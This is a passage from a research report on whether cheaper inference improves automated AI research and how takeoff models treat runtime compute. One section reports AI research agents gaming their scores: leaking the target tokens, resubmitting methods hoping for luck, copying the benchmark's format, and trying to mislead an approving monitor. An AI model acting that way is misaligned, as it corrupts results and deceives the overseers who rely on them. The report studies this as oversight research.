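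With the same number of ideas, the evolutionary search clearly beat independent sampling. Independent sampling uses each test only to accept or reject one idea, whereas the search also uses it to decide what to try next. *Tree-search* agents work similarly. They keep a branching record of programs they have tried, pick a promising one, change it and run the new version. Methods like these get more out of each test, which helps when only a few tests can be run.

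Only Claude Opus 4.5 kept finding better ideas over the ten rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 soon stopped improving. These models are about a year old, so newer ones may keep improving for longer.

Si and colleagues also used the scores to train a model with RL to write better ideas. Its average idea improved, but its best one didn't. By the end, 119 of the 128 ideas in a batch were versions of the same two simple changes, up from 51 at the start. Ideas that followed longer thinking tended to be more complicated, and the system was less likely to get their code running. An idea whose code failed scored zero, so RL trained the model to think less and propose simpler ideas. In effect, the verifier rejected good ideas that were hard to implement. A better coding agent might fix this, but the result suggests that a poor verifier can cancel out the benefit of longer thinking.

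The search was cheap, at about $8 per test, because none of the experiments tested whether the winning ideas would work at a larger scale.

### When agents exploit the score

Searching for high scores also turns up ways to score well without doing the task. In early versions of the small-model experiment, agents several times changed the model so that it had access to the words it was supposed to predict. Si and colleagues then locked the evaluation settings and made the model predict one token at a time. In the RL experiment, they moved the scoring code to a separate file that the agents couldn't change.

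Chen and colleagues looked for cheating more systematically. A monitor read the records of 1,601 methods, including the agents' chains of thought, and confirmed cheating in 39 (2.4%). Some of the 39 involved more than one kind of cheating.

- In 26 cases, an agent submitted the same method again in the hope of a luckier score.
- In 10, it wrote training data that copied the format of the benchmark.
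- In 8, it tried to mislead the monitor that approved its plan.

Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its failure, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked well.

A low rate of cheating can still matter in a large search. If each method has a 2.4% chance of involving cheating, a search through 150 methods has a 97% chance of including at least one case. If cheating raises scores, selection will favour it. Selection also favours methods that score well by luck. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores varied randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the winner would look about 2.6 points better than it was. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias in their comparison with human ideas. A fresh test of the winner removes the bias but requires one more experiment.

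More samples therefore require stricter checks. Holding back a benchmark for the final test takes few resources when experiments last half an hour, but more when each one is a large training run. Monitoring the agents mostly takes inference, so it gets cheaper as the research does. Monitoring was fairly easy in this study because the agents weren't trying hard to hide what they did. Chen and colleagues warn that an agent more intent on high scores could tamper with the evaluation itself or report only its best runs.

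## What developers do with cheaper inference

When tokens get cheaper, a developer can run more AI researchers or let each one think for longer. The better choice depends on how many can usefully work at once, so there is no single theoretical answer. Outsiders can see part of what developers have done, since prices, benchmark results and rough token totals are public. But nearly all of this information is about what customers can buy, not how developers run their own research.

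### Three uses for a saving

The cost of inference is the product of three numbers:

inference spending = number of tasks × tokens per task × cost per token

If the cost per token falls tenfold, a developer can spend the same money on ten times as many tokens for each task or on ten times as many tasks. It can also do the same amount of work as before for a tenth of the cost. If that work is for customers, the developer can lower its prices. If it is internal research, the savings free chips for training, experiments or customers.

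A total token count can't distinguish between the first two uses. Doing so requires separate figures for the number of tasks and the tokens per task, for the same kind of work over time. Even then, two other changes can look like more thinking or hide it. Tasks can get longer, since building a whole program takes more tokens than fixing a bug, even if the agent thinks no harder about each step. A developer can also spend the saving on a larger model, which raises the cost per token again.

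### Supply and demand for tokens

The capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for compute capacity, according to a November 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. The estimate combines chip sales with a new index of chip performance. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the index accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP per second. Agents tend to work with long contexts, which need a lot of memory, so they gain more from the newest chips than FLOP per second alone suggests. This gain comes from hardware, so a software feedback loop on a fixed stock of chips wouldn't benefit from it.

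Demand seems to have grown even faster. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated in May that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold a year, while token use was growing about tenfold. If both trends continued until the spare capacity ran out, the average chip time per token would then have to fall by about two-thirds a year, through smaller models or better software.

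The demand figure is based on two rough proxies. One is the total for Google's products, which had reached 1.2 billion tokens a second, including both the text the models read and the text they wrote. Search summaries probably make up much of this total, so its growth may come largely from more tasks rather than more thinking per task. The other is an outside estimate for all providers, which had also grown about tenfold in a year. Neither proxy separates large models from small ones.

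Longer tasks also need more chip time than their token counts suggest. Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia's newest installed chips, if they all ran the large open model Kimi K2.6, could generate 20 billion tokens a second when each request came with 8,000 tokens of text to read, but only 500 million when it came with 128,000. Developers whose customers move from short questions to long agentic jobs can therefore run short of chips even as short answers get cheaper.

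Developers have passed on some of the savings as lower prices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost half as much per token as the older and weaker Claude 2, and GPT-4o was four to six times cheaper than GPT-4 at launch. The price of a fixed level of capability has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level, according to an older estimate from Epoch AI. Subscription prices mostly stayed the same, while companies added more expensive tiers, such as ChatGPT Pro at $200 a month. Subscribers who still pay $20 a month benefit from the savings by getting better answers or more of them.

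Scarcity can raise prices. The hourly cost of renting a chip rose by about 30% between the start of 2026 and May, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Anthropic cut customers' quotas at busy times. Epoch AI expected the largest models to become more expensive and everyday users to move to smaller ones.

### Tokens and cost per task

A count of tokens per task is hard to interpret, as two leading models from September show. In Artificial Analysis' tests for *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's new model and GPT-6 Astra both scored 53 on the Intelligence Index.

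| Model | Output tokens per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, at launch discount | 62,000 | $1.99 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, at standard price | 62,000 | $3.98 |
| GPT-6 Astra (max effort) | 27,000 | $3.26 |

Argon wrote 2.3 times as many tokens to reach the same score. The price of a task can also fall while the computation behind it stays the same, as happened when Google's temporary discount halved the price.

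Successive models from one developer don't use steadily more tokens either. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI in effect replaced many cheap tokens with fewer expensive ones, at about the same cost per coding task. Its later Sol models matched or nearly matched Astra's scores at a fraction of the cost. Anthropic, by contrast, released Claude Fable 5.2, which is slow and expensive.

Developers therefore seem to use cheaper inference both to sell the previous generation's quality for less and to build a new leading model that uses more inference compute. This evidence comes from benchmark runs, mostly at the highest effort setting. It shows how much thinking developers offer, but not how much customers choose to buy or how much developers give their own agents.

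### Whether longer tasks cost more for each hour of work

Ord argues, in an essay summarised in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, that most recent gains in reasoning come from using more compute each time a model runs. If so, AI agents could be getting better while also becoming more expensive to run.

To test this, Ord (2025), in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, used measurements from METR. A model's *50% time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR had published a chart of how each model's horizon, H, grew with the amount spent on a task, C. Ord divided one by the other:

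hourly cost = C / H

This cost is lowest where a 1% increase in spending lengthens the horizon by 1%, which Ord calls the sweet spot. Beyond that point, the same percentage increase in spending lengthens the horizon by less, and Ord treats a model as saturated once a 10% increase lengthens its horizon by only 1%.

At their most cost-effective task lengths, the models cost between $0.40 and $40 an hour, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. They cost much more near the longest tasks they can do. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. By these figures, a horizon 2.7 times as long took about 25 times as much spending per task. Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour.

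Ord called the evidence moderate and listed several weaknesses, including the small number of models. METR had also estimated the costs of o3 and GPT-5 from the prices of o1, an especially expensive model, and those two models account for much of the upward trend.

Anders Cairns Woodruff reached the opposite conclusion in *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting less affordable*, using METR's records of individual tasks. For each model, Woodruff took the successful attempts at tasks close to the model's 50% horizon and compared their cost with the cost of a person doing the same work. Recent leading models cost about 3% as much as the person, and this percentage hadn't risen as models improved.

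Most of the disagreement arises because Ord's C is the maximum that the model may spend on any task, not what it spends on a typical one. Raising that maximum lets a model finish a few very long tasks, which lengthens its estimated horizon. Ord's method then divides a budget large enough for a four-hour task by a horizon of, say, 1.6 hours. In Woodruff's data, GPT-5 spent a median of $1.29 on the one- to two-hour tasks it completed, but it needed a budget of more than $10 to reach a horizon in that range.

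Woodruff also asked how fast the horizon would grow if companies refused to pay more than a set fraction of the human cost. With caps from a quarter down to a thirty-second, it still doubled about every three months, much as it did without a cap. This is good evidence that the trend doesn't depend on rising spending for each hour of work. The 3% figure is less certain, because successful attempts may be cheaper than failed ones and Woodruff had to estimate costs from total token counts. Including failures raised the costs of o1 and o3 but left most other models' costs largely unchanged.

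So tokens per task can rise a lot without any more thinking per unit of work. At 3% of a $120 hourly wage, a one-hour task costs $3.60 and an eight-hour task costs $28.80, but the budget per hour of human work replaced is the same. Premise 5, however, is about a developer giving the same research task a larger budget because tokens got cheaper, and METR's data doesn't show whether any developer does that.

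### What is known about use inside the laboratories

Leading developers have enough compute to run very large numbers of AI researchers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew from the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Anthropic probably had over a million and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Together, the three companies used 20–30% of the world's operating AI compute.

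A company's total compute is a poor guide to how much it uses for research, because customers use the same chips. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute, but about half of its machine-learning compute went to its cloud business, which serves outside customers and also sells access to Gemini. Epoch AI's best guess is that Google DeepMind used slightly less than half of the company's total. SemiAnalysis' *Gemini is cooked but GCP is cooking* argued that the cloud business had won a long fight with the Gemini team over chips. The same article said DeepMind had no chance of catching up with the leading models, but Gemini 4 Argon later did, so the article's account of Google's priorities deserves some caution.

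Public spending estimates, such as the 60:40 split for Anthropic in 2025, separate research and development from inference. But "research and development" covers final training runs, experiments, synthetic data and any automated researchers. No public figure covers automated researchers alone, so outsiders can't tell whether developers use 1% or 20% of their compute to run them.

Epoch AI puts Anthropic's bill for chips and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026. One per cent of that would keep about 11,000 agents running day and night for those three months at $4 an hour each, the inference cost per agent in the experiment by Chen and colleagues. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* includes an estimate that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents at once. These are the numbers of agents the money or chips could support, and developers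 may use those resources quite differently.

The most direct figures on internal use cover companies' general staff. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which Epoch AI converts to about a million output tokens per employee per day. That is roughly what two AI agents wrote in eight-hour runs on the research benchmark that Chan and colleagues used. Apple reportedly lets some software engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens. Neither figure shows how much of the use was research, or whether people used more tokens per task when prices fell.

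Anthropic has published more about its models' output than about the compute they use. Its *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote a large share of the company's code by May 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* gives the share as more than 80% of production code and adds that engineers shipped eight times as much code per day in the second quarter as in 2024, but it describes the real productivity gain as unclear. A developer could get these results by running more coding agents, without any improvement in research judgment.

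### Google DeepMind's two accounts of its progress

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that some parts of the work were becoming automated but that people remained involved.

The two findings are consistent. Suppose coding takes 30% of a research project and AI makes it ten times faster. The other 70% takes as long as before, so the project goes only 1.37 times as fast. Even this assumes that the time saved isn't lost waiting for chips or for people to review the code.

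Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Google DeepMind, sounded more optimistic in an interview on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026) notes that Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, and that Kavukcuoglu didn't claim recursive self-improvement could run without people.

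The situation may have changed between October and late November, but both accounts could be true even if it didn't. AI could be a major factor in progress without speeding it up, if it only offsets research getting harder. A fast release schedule is also different from fast research. Four versions of Gemini 4 came out in five weeks, but they made different trade-offs between speed and depth, and releasing them close together doesn't require faster research. An executive's interview remarks are also weaker evidence than a formal assessment, although Google was assessing itself.

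We can't learn much from either account about whether cheaper inference improves research. DeepMind's overall pace depends on its chips, staff and data, and on the difficulty of the remaining problems, as well as on its automated researchers. A moderate effect would also be hard for outsiders to detect. If training efficiency would otherwise grow tenfold a year, making research 20% faster through longer thinking would raise that to about 16-fold. Both rates are within Epoch AI's 80% interval for the current rate, which runs from twofold to fiftyfold.

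The October finding is evidence against a very large effect from the way DeepMind was using AI at the time. But Google hasn't published how many tokens its automated researchers used, or whether their token budgets grew as inference got cheaper. If those budgets were small, the finding doesn't show what larger ones would do.

A developer could test whether more inference compute improves the quality of automated research by randomly giving some tasks ten times the usual thinking budget, keeping the model and the experiment compute the same, and comparing the results. It could also check its records to see whether its researchers raise the budget per task or start more tasks when a cheaper model arrives.

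## How published takeoff models treat runtime compute

Public data can't show how developers will divide cheaper tokens between running more AI researchers and letting each one think longer, so anyone who builds a takeoff model has to assume an answer. Some modellers state the assumption, while others make it implicitly through their choice of variables. Readers can identify it by checking whether runtime efficiency has its own variable, what cheaper inference changes in the model, and whether longer thinking can replace training compute.

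### Two requirements for every task

Davidson's 2023 Full Takeoff Model covers the whole economy. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, its three core equations give the output of goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each combines capital, human labour and effective compute, and the results determine how much capital, compute and automation the next time step starts with.

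Every cognitive task in the model has a training requirement and a runtime requirement, and AI can automate the task only when developers have enough compute for both.

In the central settings of Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, training AI that can do all cognitive tasks requires 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Davidson guesses that AI able to do only 20% of tasks, weighted by their economic value, would need about four orders of magnitude less, though a gap of one or eight wouldn't be surprising. The runtime requirements are 10¹⁷ FLOP per second for the hardest tasks and 10¹⁵ for the first 20%. This range is narrower because a model that takes ten times as much compute to run typically takes a hundred times as much to train.

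In the model, a single level of software multiplies the physical compute available for both training and running AIs. Davidson notes that training and runtime efficiency could grow at different rates, but mostly treats them as one. Better software therefore speeds up research by making the largest training run more effective, so AI can do more tasks, and by letting the same chips run more AIs on each task that AI already does.

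Researcher quality enters these models mainly as a fixed multiplier. Davidson assumes that AI researchers have a one-time advantage over human ones of a factor of about 60, the product of 10 for speed, 3 for not sleeping or taking time off, and 2 for motivation. The factor of 10 comes from the parallelism penalty. If the exponent on the number of researchers is 2/3, one researcher working a thousand times as fast is worth 1,000^(1/3), or 10, times as much as a thousand working at normal speed. Davidson considered a further factor of 100 for copying only the most productive worker, but left it out for research because human researchers are already close to the top.

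In the model's main forecast, the median date for AI that could automate all cognitive work was 2045. The median takeoff time, measured from when AI could automate 20% of that work to when it could automate all of it, was 3.6 years. Both figures assume that AI reaches the 100% level before 2100. Takeoff time depends heavily on AI's own contribution to progress. In the central scenario, which is separate from the main forecast, takeoff lasted 5 years with that contribution and 14 years without it.

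### Why running costs rarely hold the model back

According to a comment on *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, the default assumption is that training the first AI able to do everything takes about 13 orders of magnitude more compute than running it for one human working year. The compute for a single training run could therefore run the AI for about ten trillion working years.

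Davidson also gives a rough calculation of how quickly automated researchers might double the efficiency of software. Suppose 20,000 good human researchers now take two years to do it, which is 40,000 researcher-years. By the time AI takes over, the easy improvements are gone and a doubling takes a hundred times as much work, or 4 million researcher-years. A developer has just finished a four-month training run of 10³² FLOP and uses a tenth of the same chips for research. If each AI researcher needs 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, the chips can run about 100 million of them, and the first doubling takes about two weeks. (Davidson's own figure is about a month.)

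The result depends heavily on each researcher needing little compute. If the first ones needed 1,000 times as much runtime compute to match a human, the chips could run only 100,000 of them, and the same doubling would take 40 years. Davidson thought it possible that AI would be very expensive to run when it first learned a task, but expected compute to be cheap enough that this would rarely delay automation.

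### Letting runtime compute make up for a smaller training run

In the standard version of Davidson's model, an AI that falls just short of a task's training requirement can't do the task by thinking for longer. Davidson also built a version in which spare runtime compute can make up for missing training compute. The *Takeoff speeds report* explains that in this version AI can fully automate software research much earlier, because there is so much runtime compute to spare.

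The size of the effect can be estimated from the central settings. Suppose a developer's largest training run takes four months and the same chips then run the finished model. If the run falls one OOM short of the requirement, the developer also has a tenth as many chips, and each AI needs x OOMs more inference compute, where x is the exchange rate. The number of AIs therefore falls by 1 + x OOMs for each missing OOM of training. Davidson suggested that a hundred times the thinking time might make up for a run ten times too small, which would make x equal to 2.

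| Largest training run | AIs the chips can run (x = 1) | AIs the chips can run (x = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Meets the requirement | 1 trillion | 1 trillion |
| 1 OOM short | 10 billion | 1 billion |
| 2 OOMs short | 100 million | 1 million |
| 3 OOMs short | 1 million | 1,000 |

Even at the worse exchange rate, a developer two orders of magnitude short could run a million AIs that each match a human researcher, compared with the 20,000 people in Davidson's calculation. A million is far too few to replace the world's workforce, so the trade-off brings research automation forward by more than the automation of other work. Davidson's rough estimate is that effective compute grows about 2.7-fold a year before AI does much of the research. At that rate, two orders of magnitude take 4.6 years.

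This differs from the use of thinking in premise 5. Here the AIs think for longer only to reach the standard that a larger training run would have given them. Once the training run is large enough, further cheap inference again goes into running more copies.

The trade-off was disabled by default when an outside reviewer read a draft of the report. The reviewer rated this a high-severity problem in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, because the results were very sensitive to the setting and developers would almost certainly make such trades in practice. The reviewer wanted the default changed to a reasonable value.

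The disagreement was partly about how many orders of magnitude (OOMs) the trade-off extends over. The reviewer quotes Davidson as saying that the empirical evidence supported "at least a few OOMs, but no more without additional tricks", but that a theoretical argument seemed to support trading almost without limit. The reviewer saw no conflict between theory and evidence, and had worked out a theoretical model in which the trade-off stops at about three OOMs.

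The reviewer doesn't specify whether those are OOMs of training or of inference. At an x of 2, three OOMs of inference would replace only one and a half OOMs of training, or about three and a half years at Davidson's rough pace. Three OOMs of training would be worth about seven years. Later evidence supports the lower figure for most techniques. Villalobos and Atkinson found that repeated sampling could replace three OOMs of training when checking takes little compute, but that most other techniques could replace only about one.

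A cap also fits another part of Davidson's report. Davidson expected some of the gains from better software for automated researchers to let AI do things it couldn't have done before, even with almost unlimited time to think. No amount of inference compute could substitute for those gains, so an exchange rate can't represent them.

### Other problems the reviewer found

The reviewer also doubted that measures of algorithmic efficiency could capture new ways of using a model. The reviewer compared chain-of-thought prompting, then new, to "going from system 1 to system 2 thinking", meaning from quick intuition to deliberate reasoning, and thought a similar technique might bring human-level AI within a few years, sooner than the Full Takeoff Model could predict. OpenAI's o1 later showed that the reviewer was right to worry about this kind of advance. The Full Takeoff Model can represent such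 an advance only as a jump in the level of software or, with the optional setting, as a trade between runtime and training compute.

A second high-severity objection concerned how software combines with hardware. In the model, better software multiplies effective compute by the same factor at every scale. The reviewer preferred an exponent, so that better software helps more in larger training runs. The evidence was that an older type of network, to match a transformer (the design behind today's language models), needed compute that grew as the 1.18th power of the transformer's. A multiplier that fits runs of 10²⁴ FLOP would then be about 150 times too small at 10³⁶ FLOP. With three such advances, it would be several million times too small.

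If the reviewer is right, improvements in training efficiency help large developers more than small-scale measurements suggest. But the argument relies on a single design change, and many improvements may have no such effect. Better methods of searching or reasoning at inference might also help more at larger compute budgets. If a method makes performance rise more steeply with the amount of thinking, its benefit grows with the budget, so a single multiplier can't describe it.

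The reviewer's third high-severity objection was to Davidson's estimate of the gap between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AI that can do all of them. Some of Davidson's evidence came from the range of human skill in a single field, such as Go. The reviewer argued that this was the wrong kind of evidence and could make the gap look much too large or much too small, because some fields are much harder for AI than others. Comparisons between fields, and between brains of different sizes, at least give lower limits, and the reviewer thought Davidson should have used the largest of these instead of averaging them. A wider gap would make takeoff slower. The reviewer therefore expected the model's takeoff to be too slow if a new reasoning trick arrived, and too fast if progress continued as Davidson assumed.

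The reviewer rated two further problems as medium. One was the lack of any test against past data, such as starting the model in 2012 and checking its predictions for the next ten years. The other was the delay between inventing an improvement and using it. Growth can keep accelerating only if this delay shrinks towards zero. Runtime improvements come closest to meeting that condition because a developer can often apply them to a model it has already trained.

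### Counting better training and cheaper running together

An appendix to Davidson's report contains a second, much simpler model with separate variables for training and runtime efficiency. Davidson uses it to ask whether software progress could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips.

The developer in the appendix has 1,000 units of compute in each period. It trains a model from scratch and uses the rest of the compute to run copies that do research. Davidson rounds the exchange rate from Jones's Hex experiments to 1, so doubling training compute halves the inference compute needed for a given result. The best split is then half for training and half for running copies. Suppose one period of research is enough to double one or both kinds of efficiency.

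| What has improved since the first period | Compute for training | Compute for running | Research done (first period = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 500 | 500 | 1 |
| Runtime efficiency doubles | 500 | 500 | 2 |
| Both double, and the developer trains an equally capable model | 250 | 750 | 3 |
| Both double, and the developer trains a more capable model | 500 | 500 | 4 |

In the last row, cheaper running doubles the amount of research and better training doubles it again. The two gains multiply, so what matters is the sum of their returns. Let r_runtime be the number of times runtime efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research, and r_training the same for training efficiency. Progress accelerates if

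r_runtime + r_training > 1

which is a much lower bar than requiring either to exceed 1 alone. Davidson expected r_training to be the larger of the two, because training includes running the model many times, so most runtime improvements also make training cheaper. If so, progress accelerates whenever r_runtime is above 0.5.

The model treats a better-trained automated researcher as one that needs less runtime compute to get the same result, and the developer uses the saved compute to get more results. This is reasonable for choosing a move in Hex, where more search can make up for a weaker network. It is less convincing for research that a weaker model could not produce even with unlimited thinking. The appendix also lets the developer retrain every period, and it assumes that the exchange rate between quality and runtime compute stays the same however far software improves.

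### Where the estimates of r come from

To estimate r, Davidson divided the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. OpenAI's image-recognition data showed runtime efficiency growing at about 55% a year, while the number of computer-vision researchers grew at about 19%, which gave an r of 2.9. Davidson then reduced this estimate three times. Effort on this benchmark had probably grown faster than the field, which lowered r to 2.2. About a quarter of the gains looked like one-time savings from caring about compute costs for the first time, which lowered it to about 1.7. Returns would also probably fall by a third before AI could take over the research, which left an r of 1.1.

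The table gives this estimate and the others in the report, before and after similar adjustments.

| Evidence | First estimate of r | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of running image-recognition systems | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Cost of training image-recognition systems | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| A broader study of image models | 4 | 1.5 |
| A survey of algorithms, mostly outside machine learning | 2.5 | 1.2 |
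| Progress in six fields, including new capabilities | 7 | 2 |

The adjustments matter more than the data. Each first estimate puts r well above the threshold, but most of the adjusted ones are so close to it that a slightly larger discount would reverse the conclusion. Davidson called the last row extremely rough because it assumes that spending on software research grew as fast as spending on chip research. The Full Takeoff Model uses an r of 1.25, half the value implied by one version of the image-recognition data, with a range from 0.8 to 5.

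Only the last row includes much of the benefit from researchers becoming more capable, and Davidson thought this could be the larger part. One argument draws on studies of human brain size, intelligence and income, which suggest, "extrapolating heroically", that a brain twice as large would be about eight times as productive. If AI had a learning method that scaled as well, doubling efficiency would increase research output eightfold, and progress would accelerate even if each doubling of cumulative research raised efficiency by only a third of a doubling. This is weak evidence, because people's brains differ in size by only around 10%, and nobody knows whether the relationship holds for a doubling.

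Davidson gave a 50% chance that progress would accelerate solely from reductions in the compute needed to run AI systems. Including better capabilities raised the estimate to 85%, and accounting for two possible bottlenecks lowered it to 65%. Davidson guessed that the acceleration would last for two to three orders of magnitude of software improvement.

The first bottleneck was experiment compute. If an experiment uses about as much compute as running the system under study, doubling runtime efficiency halves the compute each experiment needs. A fixed number of chips is then enough as long as each doubling needs no more than twice as many experiments as the last. But more capable systems may take more compute to run, so experiments on them wouldn't necessarily need less compute.

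Davidson also considered that some software progress may depend on having more hardware. To test this, researchers compared a 1998 chess program with one from 2021 at two different amounts of compute. The new program matched the old one with a hundred times less compute at the smaller amount and about 500 times less at the larger, which suggests that new software benefits from new hardware. But the gap in playing strength was slightly narrower at the larger amount, so Davidson found the result ambiguous.

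### Forethought's models of 2025

Eth and Davidson's toy model of March 2025 includes only improvements in runtime efficiency, so more efficient inference increases the number of AI researchers but not their quality. Their wider argument allows for smarter researchers by converting a capability gain into an equivalent number of software doublings. If a new model makes the workforce as productive as four times as many copies of the old one, that counts as two doublings.

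This method makes unlike improvements easy to add up, but it assumes that some number of extra copies always has the same value as a smarter researcher. It also leaves out how a developer should respond when tokens get cheaper. Longer thinking could count as several doublings, less than one or none, depending on the task. Greenblatt's formula, by contrast, has separate terms for cost, speed and output per token.

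Forethought followed with a simulation in August 2025. It has one variable for software, S, which covers training methods, runtime efficiency and o1-style techniques for using more inference. Research labour, L, is proportional to S when the stock of chips is fixed. In their simplest form, the equations are

L ∝ S and S ∝ (cumulative L)^r

and together they give

growth rate of S ∝ S^(1 − 1/r)

so r = 1 is again the threshold for acceleration. The simulation draws r from a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. It also varies the initial boost from automating research and the distance to the limits of software.

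Progress would be much faster at the top of that range for r than at the bottom. If the first doubling of software takes a month and r stays constant, a 32-fold improvement takes about eight years at an r of 0.4, four months at 1.2 and ten weeks at 3.6. Given this uncertainty, Forethought put the chance of more than three years of AI progress within one year at about 60%, and the chance of more than ten years at about 20%.

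Combining everything in S is practical because a forecaster doesn't need to know how developers use their tokens. If longer thinking makes researchers better, S already includes that gain, but the forecaster can't vary it separately. Someone who believes that cheaper inference improves research judgment would have to raise r or the initial boost, and estimates of these inputs based on past progress may already include some of the same gain. The single variable also doesn't account for runtime improvements usually taking effect sooner than training improvements.

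### Models built around research skills

The takeoff supplement to *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, divides takeoff into stages of ability. The first is a superhuman coder. With 5% of its compute, a developer can run 30 times as many of these coders as it has human research engineers, and each finishes coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer. The next is an AI that also matches the best human researchers at the rest of AI research, including research taste.

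For each stage, the forecasters estimated how long people would need to reach the next one without AI, then divided by the speed-up that AI provides. They put the speed-up at 5 for superhuman coders and 25 for superhuman researchers, so a step that would take people ten years would take two years with the coders and about five months with the researchers. The large difference between these speed-ups shows how much the forecasters valued judgment. The definition of the first stage already includes the number and speed of the coders, so later falls in token prices have no separate effect. In the supplement, a developer also cannot reach the second stage by giving superhuman coders more time to think.

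The AI Futures Model, which members of the same group released in December 2025, treats coding and research taste as continuous. Inference compute supplies automated coding labour, while taste improves with effective training compute and makes each experiment more valuable. The distinction helps with premise 4, because a developer that can't run more experiments can still choose better ones. If TasteVal's result for Claude Opus 5 is a good guide, a larger thinking budget can also make a model's experiments more productive without further training, but the AI Futures Model has no direct way to include that effect.

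*Pseudocode for the model*, a set of notes for another takeoff simulation, describes research in more detail. The simulation starts with 10,000 possible experiments, each with its own gain in algorithmic efficiency and its own times for designing the experiment, designing and writing the software, running the experiment and analysing the results. Better AI, measured by effective compute, shortens these steps. The notes list variation in research taste as a feature still to be added. It would matter here because a researcher who chose the best experiments would progress much faster than one who chose at random, even if both finished each experiment equally quickly.

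GATE, Epoch AI's 2025 model of AI and the economy, is closer to the Full Takeoff Model. The largest training run, measured in effective compute, determines which tasks AI can do, and the compute available for inference determines how much work it does. More efficient inference therefore works like a larger supply of AI labour. This is a sensible starting point for studying wages and output, which depend heavily on the number of workers, but it is little help in studying research that depends on a few very good ideas.

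Some smaller takeoff models treat the difference between training and inference more explicitly. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* has a parameter for the asymmetry between the two. It concludes that work on software efficiency, especially large-scale scaffolding (the programs that organise many calls to a model), could make takeoff slower, probably because developers would use up some easy improvements before AI could exploit them all at once. If so, making inference cheaper now would leave somewhat less room for fast progress later.

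### The three answers

None of these models lets the developer choose between starting another researcher and having an existing one think for longer. The table shows what each model does instead.

| Model | Is runtime efficiency a separate variable? | What does cheaper inference buy? | Can thinking replace training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model (2023) | No, one level of software covers training and running | More AIs on each automated task | Only with an optional setting, off by default |
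| Davidson's appendix model (2023) | Yes | More research from the same compute | Yes, at a fixed exchange rate based on Hex |
| Eth and Davidson's toy model (March 2025) | Yes, it is the only kind of efficiency | More copies | No |
| Forethought's simulation (August 2025) | No, it is part of software | More research labour | Not separately, since o1-style techniques count as software |
| *AI 2027* takeoff supplement (2025) | No | Nothing separate, since the first stage fixes number and speed | No |
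| AI Futures Model (December 2025) | No | More automated coding labour | No, research taste depends on effective training compute |
| GATE (2025) | No | More AI labour | No, the largest training run determines which tasks AI can do |

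## Adding inference-bought quality to a takeoff model

According to Conclusion 6, runtime efficiency raises the quality of automated researchers and strengthens the feedback loop. To test this, a modeller has to let the developer choose between running more copies and having each one think for longer. The modeller can combine both into one software variable, link separate training and runtime variables with an exchange rate, or set a minimum quality for each research task that copies can reach by thinking for long enough.

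### One variable for all software

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), which presents the August 2025 simulation, measures all software progress in equivalent copies, as Eth and Davidson do. The conversion to equivalent copies has a large effect on r.

Forethought starts from an r of 1.4, based on data on the training efficiency of image-recognition systems. It guesses that using a doubling of training efficiency to train a better model is worth doubling the number of copies twice, which raises r to 2.8. Improvements to already trained models, including the techniques behind o1, raise it to about 4. Forethought then lowers r to 3 because experiment compute stays fixed, to 1.7 because researchers no longer get larger hardware to invent algorithms for, and to 1.2 because returns will probably worsen before AI takes over the research.

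The single variable doesn't show how much of the total comes from longer thinking, so it is easy to count those gains twice. The step from 2.8 to 4 already includes o1-style gains, so a forecaster who raises the 1.2 because automated researchers can now think for longer is counting some of them again.

A safer starting point is an estimate that covers only the cost of running AI. Forethought puts this at 1 to 2 before the reductions, and applying the first two reductions in the same proportions would lower it to roughly 0.4 to 0.8. The modeller can then add the benefit of longer thinking explicitly.

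### Separate variables with an exchange rate

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, separate training, inference and experiment compute. For a calibration, they suggest measuring the work that AI researchers do as

effective AI labour = K × C^γ

where K is inference compute, C is the capability of the model and γ is the value of capability relative to quantity. Using the survey by Villalobos and Atkinson, they put γ at 0.15 to 0.3. On their scale, one OOM of training compute raises C by about 6.5 OOMs, so it raises effective labour by between one and two OOMs. This is the exchange rate again, since it is also how many OOMs of inference compute would have the same effect.

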